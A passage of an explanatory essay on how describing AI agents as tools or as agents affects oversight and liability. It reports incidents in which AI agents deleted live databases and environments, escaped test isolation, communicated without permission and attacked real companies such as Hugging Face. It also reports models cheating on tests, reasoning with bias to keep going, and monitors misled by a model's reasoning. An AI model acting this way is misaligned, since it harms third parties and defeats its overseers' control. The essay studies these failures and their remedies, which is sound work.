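Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied within two days that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit also began separating the database an agent works on during development from the one that holds an app's real data. Lemkin's freeze had depended on the agent following an instruction, but an agent without access to the real data can't delete it even if it ignores instructions. The company also improved its system for restoring earlier versions and added a mode in which users can plan changes without the agent making any.

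Replit could have blamed Lemkin, and the Fast Company article stressed that people who build software with agents may misunderstand what the agents can do. But many of Replit's customers use an agent because they can't write the code themselves, so they are poorly placed to catch its mistakes, and a warning to be careful would have helped them little. Keeping development and live data separate was already ordinary practice in software, so ignorance does not explain why Replit had not done it earlier.

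### Amazon and "user error"

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an outage in Cost Explorer, a service that customers use to track their spending. It lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the *Financial Times* reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on.

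Amazon published a rebuttal, which GeekWire called unusually pointed, to a newspaper report about an outage involving an AI agent. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", specifically an employee role with the wrong access permissions, and wrote that the same thing "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not)". It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and denied the newspaper's report of a second outage. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same mistake, but pointed out that an agent had made it this time.

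Amazon's statement is a clear example of tool framing because it describes the agent as one more developer tool and attributes the failure to its user. Amazon made the statement after the outage, so it may have been only a defence. Amazon may also have made a decision before the outage that would be stronger evidence. flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a critical blog post, cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that Amazon treated AI tools as extensions of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions as that person.

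If that is accurate, framing the agent as a tool determined how much it could change without a second person's approval. However, letting a program use its operator's permissions is the easiest way to set it up, so convenience could also explain the decision. Amazon was also in a hurry for its staff to use AI, and its leaders had set a target of 80 per cent weekly use, according to Engadget.

Amazon blamed the user, but it also added what it called "numerous safeguards", including a rule that a colleague must review access to live systems. Calling the agent an ordinary tool did not stop the company from tightening the controls on it. The review depends on a colleague to catch mistakes, so automation complacency could weaken it. The review also doesn't make the agent less likely to delete something it should have repaired.

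The user in this case was an Amazon employee. Amazon was both designer and user, as Knight Capital was with its trading router, so it could not pass the problem to anyone else by calling it user error. But Amazon also sells Kiro by subscription, and a customer who gives the agent too much access may have to set up a similar review without Amazon's help.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. OpenAI intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

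Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The company made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI's security staff received no alert about the agents until 19 July, and they connected them to the attack the next day.

Three outside researchers later examined what the agents had done. Two came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The public had previously believed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's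 *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident". It emphasised how capable the models were and described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the tests. It also said it had deliberately left its safeguards off, and promised better protection and monitoring during tests. In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the security company Recorded Future argued that the emphasis on the models' capabilities was misplaced.

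OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It blamed misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. The agents had cheated on tests, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI wrote that agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", which is nearly the opposite of calling them mere tools. It still accepted responsibility, and said that it had failed to extend its usual safeguards to these tests and that staff had missed early warnings.

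The tests contributed to the agents' behaviour. The 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had given persistent agents many problems that may have had no solution, without giving them a good way to stop.

The two reports differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI named looking up answers online as a primary motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many already had answers and expected the scorer to check how they got them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents could not have gained points by continuing.

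OpenAI already had much of what it needed to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Running the model with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to attack computer systems more than a hundredfold. The monitoring in use by August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke in. OpenAI was monitoring many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests.

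One internal team had also seen an agent communicating and reaching the internet in late May, nearly eight weeks before the alert that led to an investigation. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant that observation was. Knight Capital's staff had similarly overlooked early warnings.

The outside investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or its planned remedies. The three researchers worked at the company for a total of six days without payment, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study and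 to provide $100 million of computing resources for cyber defence.

### OpenAI's pauses, monitoring and safety cases

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for completing tasks, on its newest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had first linked the pause to Astra. OpenAI's explanation of the attack therefore can't account for the whole pause.

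OpenAI's other measures correspond more closely to the causes it named. The agents had escaped their restrictions, so OpenAI strengthened the barriers around them and limited their internet access. They had persisted with impossible tasks, so it began rewarding models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. It was also developing training to make models distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and stay within their permissions.

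OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covered. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not intend to charge customers for this.

At first, the monitoring still relied on people to decide quickly. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had exchanged more than 500 messages and files an hour on average, so they could have done a lot in the hour before a pause.

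OpenAI later made it faster to stop its models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company announced in November that it trains its models without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop the output of models in research within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, so the company still depends on someone noticing any danger that does not trigger an automatic stop.

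In September OpenAI proposed a further change in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, about how much risk a system poses. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because models become complex in new ways as they grow more capable. By contrast, the British companies that developed automatic landing could list the parts of an autopilot and work out how each might fail, and they had to satisfy a regulator as well as themselves.

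### Anthropic's change of explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Their task was to find hidden information in a fictional company's network. They were told they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

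The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, and used what it obtained to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

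Anthropic initially considered these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to other programs. The company thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they found was part of the exercise. This explanation played down the models' role but didn't shift responsibility to a user. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, although its partner had built the test environment.

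On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions in one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the mistaken connection could not explain all the unauthorised actions.

By 9 September, Anthropic had withdrawn its first explanation. It now thought the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January,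 that its first search had missed.

This is close to a case where the description of a technology changed but the technology did not. Anthropic's July plans mainly covered test environments, monitoring and outside partners, though it also promised more training after Mythos 5's behaviour. In September it reported adding pre-release tests for the behaviour itself, including an exercise that could not be solved within the rules. But the experiments that changed the explanation also gave Anthropic a reason to add these tests, so the tests can't be attributed to the new wording.

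Some of the most extensive work also came before either explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month in April and flagged more than 10 per cent of them as faulty, including some that could be passed by cheating. To find out how such tasks affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems more than the company's ordinary models did.

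After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. It also paused some riskier training for several weeks. It introduced a system that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test before the action runs. Outside testers had to commit to new practices, such as checking that every task has a solution.

One of these practices is for testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old sentence became false when someone mistakenly allowed a connection, and it gave the model a reason to treat real systems as imaginary. The new sentence still applies if the connection is open.

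The first explanation could have done harm if Anthropic had kept it. In the company's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the environment as a simulation, based on the model's reasoning. Researchers who accepted the same reasoning would have had little cause to look for this weakness in the monitors. A separate system that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

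Training had not solved the problem by September. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would have the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's employees.

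### How the explanations affected the remedies

Each explanation pointed to a different remedy, and each remedy leaves a different weakness:

| Cause | Companies | Main changes | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's permissions | Amazon | Review by a colleague | The reviewer may miss an error |
| Weak security around the agent | Replit, OpenAI, Anthropic | Separate databases, isolation, monitoring | An agent may find a gap that nobody expected |
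| The model's behaviour | OpenAI, Anthropic | New training and tests | The model may behave differently outside tests |

Masad did not publish a full explanation at the time, so the table classifies Replit by what it changed. All four companies made it harder for an agent to do the same damage again, including Amazon, the only one to compare its agent to an ordinary tool. This counts against the idea that calling an agent a tool necessarily prevents changes to the system. The wording may still have affected how much Amazon did, but we can't tell from these cases, because a limited outage would probably have led to a smaller response than an attack by hundreds of agents, whatever the companies called their agents.

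*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a dispute between security specialists and AI safety researchers over whether the 2026 incidents were failures of security or of alignment. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. OpenAI had tested its isolation, but the agents still got through by combining unknown flaws. A company that blamed only the model or only security would either leave such flaws unfixed or keep rewarding behaviour that leads agents to look for them.

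Calling an activity a test seems to have reduced protection more than calling a system a tool. OpenAI and Anthropic both monitored their cyber tests less closely than some other uses of their models, and Anthropic acknowledged that an exercise containing only fictional targets can seem low-risk. The label "test" resembles the label "not safety-related" for an industrial controller, but the industrial label comes with a strict rule requiring separate protection, and neither AI company had an equally strict one. The companies had a good reason to switch off a model's safeguards, since they wanted to measure its full abilities, but doing so made the barriers around the test more important.

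Cost may have contributed to the earlier gaps, but it did not prevent the later changes. The companies acted faster than the regulators of steam boilers or pipelines did, but mostly through internal rules that they can relax. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and allow independent investigations of the most serious ones. This would make it harder for a company to settle on the most convenient explanation.

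In the Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the company that made the agent was also using or testing it. Responsibility will be harder to assign when a customer runs an agent that harms someone else. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, businesses that offer AI to the public, and users to secure the systems they control. A customer can limit an agent's permissions but can't retrain the model or inspect the training tasks on which it learned to cheat.

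## Whether describing AI as ordinary technology reduces oversight

Amazon compared its coding agent to any other developer tool and still tightened the controls on it. Other people play AI down without saying who is responsible for it. Some call it ordinary technology, some think it is overrated, and some argue that governments should not single it out for regulation. People can hold any of these views without the others, and the views have different consequences for oversight, though critics often treat them as one attitude.

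### Four separate claims

The claim that AI is only a tool places responsibility on the user. Elavsky (2025), in *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, complains of hearing it from academics, technology enthusiasts and business people, who usually add that "it matters how you use it". Those who make this claim reason that the same program can help one person and harm another, so people need to improve how they use it.

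Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known defenders of the view that AI is ordinary technology. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as ordinary too, so they don't use the word to mean unimportant. They argue that even powerful inventions change society slowly, because people have to build products from them and then reorganise their work.

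Others think AI is overrated. In *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, doubts that AI will match the effect of electricity. It considers the arrival of the mobile internet a bigger change for most consumers than the move from Google searches to AI prompts, but that comparison leaves out AI agents.

ITIF also argues that stringent regulation of AI is unwarranted and that rules can evolve as they did for earlier technologies. It reassures readers that medicine, law and defence still need human oversight. It therefore relies on human backup, which worked poorly in cockpits and pipeline control rooms.

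Thinking AI is overrated can also be a reason for more oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier project, AI Snake Oil, was about "dubious and harmful AI applications", according to their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A program that supposedly identifies good employees may not work, which is a reason to test it before an employer relies on it. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) dismisses fears of a "digital demon that kills us all" but thinks the problems AI causes are widespread and multiplying.

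### The 2025 case for "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor meant "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. They called AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and argued that staying in control required neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. By "tool" they meant something under human control, and they did not hold users responsible for whatever it did. In a footnote, they distinguished their view from the question of whether to think of a particular AI system as a tool or a co-worker.

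"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes improvements in AI methods from the products built with them and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve quickly, but the paper predicts that the economic and social effects will take decades. An article in Prospect gives radiology as an example. Nine years before the article, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists.

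If change is slow, people and organisations have time to stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor expected controlling AI to become a growing part of many jobs. They thought that training models to refuse harmful requests was too unreliable to be the main defence against misuse, and they wanted governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They argued that drastic restrictions would make things worse if AI turned out to be ordinary technology.

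The word "normal" caused problems from the start. The *Prospect* article was sympathetic to the argument but raised concerns about the word. Five months after the original essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the ordinary-technology view calls for a lot of oversight, but people outside AI companies would do much of that work. This became clearer in 2026, when *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, by the journalist Derek Thompson, asked whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor read it as arguing that AI's unexpected abilities justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing dangerous models. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that such restrictions would gain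 a few months at most, because rivals can soon match the leading models.

Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to help schools, hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic biology. These measures would cost AI companies nothing and would help whether or not an attacker used AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that the US government had done little of this work. If governments neglect resilience while companies face few restrictions, the public gets neither kind of protection, even if everyone involved agrees that AI is dangerous.

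### The revision of September 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They had also paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also call for research into better ways of controlling agents, meaning security measures that limit what an agent can do. They want practical versions of existing methods, and changes within companies so that staff use them.

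They kept the ordinary-technology view. They think known control methods would have prevented the attack, and that companies would do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment. They also point out that the public learned about the agents' behaviour while it was still far from causing serious harm. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and announced a research organisation that will study ways to improve it.

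The best-known advocates of viewing AI as ordinary technology want more spending on oversight, which suggests that playing AI down does not simply lead to neglect. This is weaker evidence about companies and regulators, who may remember only the reassuring part of the argument.

Describing AI as ordinary technology could reduce oversight by leading people to expect that its makers will take ordinary care. Experience with ordinary technology does not justify that expectation. Steamboat owners neglected basic precautions for decades, and Knight Capital neglected them even with its own money at stake.

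### What "tool" and "agent" can hide

Elavsky accepts that AI is a tool but denies that only its use matters. With cars, for example, seat belts save lives whether or not someone drives well, and good driving does nothing about the climate damage from oil. In *Virtual Intelligence and the Accountability Chain*, the blogger chorrocks accuses companies of "liability laundering" when they call AI a neutral instrument and blame the person who prompted it. chorrocks distinguishes these companies from makers of kitchen knives, who are not liable for stabbings, because a knife has no engagement objective.

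Tool language may also lead engineers to overlook hazards. Engineers who consider only what a user might ask for will train an agent to refuse a criminal's order to attack a company, but they may not plan for an agent that attacks a company while carrying out a harmless request. In that case, nobody pays for the barriers that would contain it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes more extreme cases, in which an agent keeps operating after its owner has died, or shell companies conceal who controls it. There may then be no user to hold responsible.

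Opponents of agent language worry that it hides people's decisions. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, object to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it to mean that a system works without a prompt at each step, while philosophers following Kant use it to mean that a being can set moral laws for itself and therefore answer for its actions. When a company attributes a deleted database to its agent's "autonomous behaviour", it leaves out the people who set the agent's permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

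*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their "agent". It adds that the phrase "algorithmic bias" already obscures the biased data and human design choices that cause the harm. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, similarly objects to President Trump's proposal to rename AI "super intelligence", arguing that such terms misdirect public concern and distort policy.

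SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that 72 per cent of an expert panel surveyed by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group agreed that governance treating AI agents as autonomous decision-makers will fail. But the article adds that naming one employee as an agent's owner can turn that person into a moral crumple zone.

In law, however, calling something an agent can increase a company's responsibility, because an agent acts for a principal, who may be liable for what the agent does. Ayres and Balkin (2024) compare AI to such an agent and argue that the people who use it should be responsible when its risks cause harm. Because AI has no intentions, they want the law to hold the people and companies that use it to objective standards. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, quoted in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI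 Agents*, argues similarly that a company is bound by contracts its human agent signs, and should not be able to avoid liability by blaming faulty software.

### The Hugging Face attack in both vocabularies

When the attack on Hugging Face is described as a tool failure, the explanation is that OpenAI ran dangerous software with reduced safeguards and too little monitoring. The obvious remedies are better isolation and monitoring. This explanation also identifies the responsible company, but mainly because OpenAI was both the model's creator and its user, as Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) points out. The explanation doesn't cover why hundreds of agents working on test problems attacked another company.

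In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) describes the same event in agent language, saying that AI models are "autonomously conducting real cyberattacks against real companies". But the title shows that Slabe does not mean to excuse OpenAI. OpenAI described the agents in similar terms and still accepted responsibility. Agent language could still have drawn attention away from OpenAI's choice of test tasks if outside researchers had not examined those tasks.

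Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra deny in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026) that the agents went rogue. They argue that a truly general intelligence would stop and question its plan when events made the plan absurd, whereas a language model only continues the plot its context began. They conclude that the attack reveals a limit on AI's intelligence, though they agree that AI poses risks. Even if they are right, OpenAI needs strong barriers, because software that can't recognise an absurd plan may carry it out.

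The attack doesn't show who is responsible when an AI's maker and user are different. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a smaller incident in Australia. Someone asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user is responsible for a hack that nobody requested if the agent is a tool, and may still be responsible, as the person who deployed it, if it is an agent in Schneier's sense.

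Axios reports a dispute over whether AI companies should be liable for all harm their agents cause or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. Describing an agent as an ordinary tool matters less under the first rule, because the company would pay either way. Under the second, a court that accepted that description might expect fewer precautions.

A European think tank called interface proposes classifying agents by their autonomy to help courts and insurers decide who is responsible. The idea comes from the law on automated vehicles, which moves responsibility from the driver to the manufacturer or software developer as the vehicle does more of the driving. Like the American aircraft law of 2020, the proposal would make legal duties depend on what a system does.

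### Programs that only assist an employer

Laws have to describe the systems they cover, so they offer a better chance of measuring a description's effects. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires independent bias audits of some programs that employers use to choose staff. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a program selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

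The law applies only when a program substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the program's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose an employer combines three marks out of 100:

| Applicant | Interview (35%) | References (35%) | Program's score (30%) | Total |
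|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 90 | 83.0 |
| B | 84 | 84 | 60 | 76.8 |

Candidate B did better in the interview and had better references, but the program's score puts candidate A ahead. The employer could argue that it needs no audit, because the score has the lowest weight of the three.

Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's Local Law 144 covers them, and only 19 audits appeared in its first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit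 of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to a summary of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

These figures are consistent with the idea that exempting assistive programs reduces oversight, but they don't show which employers were exempt and which broke the law. The number of audits over the next few years may help explain the cause. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and expects more aggressive enforcement. If the definition stays the same, a sharp rise in audits would mean that weak enforcement was probably the main problem, while few additional audits would make the narrow definition the more likely explanation.

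California's rules against employment discrimination cover programs that make decisions or help people make them. The state's privacy regulator initially proposed a similarly broad definition, but after businesses objected, it limited its rules on automated decisions to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid these rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

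California's exemption at least specifies what the human reviewer must do, but neither it nor the US exemption for medical software requires evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. Lobbying and cost explain California's narrower definition better than a belief that the software was passive, although the idea that a human makes the decision gave the regulator a basis for deciding which systems to cover. *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's regulators have increased their scrutiny of hiring programs.

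Most American states have no comparable rules. New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) finds that legislators have introduced many AI bills but passed few laws, and that those laws are limited in reach. But at least one AI company wants more regulation. OpenAI called for mandatory national legislation in September 2026, according to TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026).

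### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use in hiring. It exempts a system that does not materially influence a decision, for example because it only prepares material for a person to assess. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, guarding against relying on them too much, and being able to stop them. The requirement was due to apply in August 2026. Medsker and Virmani write that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, has pushed meaningful enforcement to 2027–2028, and that the EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI. The European Commission gave unfinished technical standards and the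 burden on businesses as its reasons for the postponement, so it can be explained without tool framing.

Existing ideas about human oversight may also be poorly suited to AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) points out that these ideas come from systems with identifiable moments when a person can step in. In its example, a research leader's agent handles dozens of messages and appointments an hour. If it handled 30 and she spent two minutes checking each, the checks would take the whole hour. She could instead look for patterns afterwards, but some harm would already have happened.

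Baum and colleagues propose that the person overseeing an agent set its rules and limits beforehand, including when it must ask for help, then inspect its records and refine the rules. They accept that this could give the overseer an illusion of control. Their example also shows that a company that treats an agent as a decision aid could assign someone to approve every action, conclude that a human is in charge, and still have almost no oversight.

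### Misuse as a defence in chatbot lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied causing his death. In its answer that November, it argued that his "misuse" of the chatbot had contributed to any harm, and that its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent.

OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit used tool framing as a legal defence. OpenAI had introduced parental controls in September, two months before it filed the answer, so the defence did not stop it from changing the product. Pressure from the lawsuit probably contributed to that change. The argument is also poor evidence of how OpenAI originally designed ChatGPT, because it appeared only after the death.

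Air Canada tried nearly the opposite defence after its chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Companies can thus try to shift blame to either the user or the machine.

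### What companies disclose about their agents

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each one, such as test results and protective barriers. They found nothing for more than half of the entries:

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
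|---|---|---|
| Business platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

Developers disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the agents. Of the 13 agents with the most advanced autonomy, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index website. Leon Staufer, the lead author, explains in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers report on the underlying language model but not on the agent built with it. Such reports leave out dangers from the agent's memory, planning and access to other software.

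Seven of the 13 business platforms described safeguards that customers could set up, but did not describe isolating the agent from other systems. Critics of tool framing would predict something close to this, because it leaves much of the safety work to customers who cannot inspect the model. It also has a practical explanation, since the developer of a general platform cannot anticipate everything customers will do with it.

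These figures measure what companies publish, and companies may do more than they publish. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and only four developers sent substantive comments. Spending and staff numbers would be better measures of oversight, but companies rarely publish comparable figures. OpenAI's estimate of its monitoring costs is an exception, and that monitoring expanded after an attack.

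Companies' safety disclosures also do not clearly follow from how they describe their agents. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, was among the most autonomous in the index, and Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to it. Yet Perplexity likened AI assistants to people rather than passive tools, arguing that they "work just like a human assistant" to justify ignoring the restrictions that websites set for automated visitors. The fullest safety reports came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, which also have far more money than most developers and attract more scrutiny.

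Transparency about AI models may also have declined. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index changed some of its questions and companies, so the scores are not fully comparable. If the decline is real, the surge of interest in "agents" in 2025 did not prevent it.

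Researchers could compare the words in companies' documents with their safety records, but they could infer little from the word "tool" alone. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) analysed research on generative AI in universities and found that texts calling AI a tool used the most verbs that described it as acting, and tended to list everything it could do. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, suggests more useful information for developers to provide: which behaviours the software enforces, which it only instructs the model to follow, and which are default settings.

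Some designers and developers interviewed by Vishwarupe and colleagues narrowed a model's tasks or added reviews until they were comfortable treating it as a tool. So researchers would also need to know whether the description or the safeguards came first.
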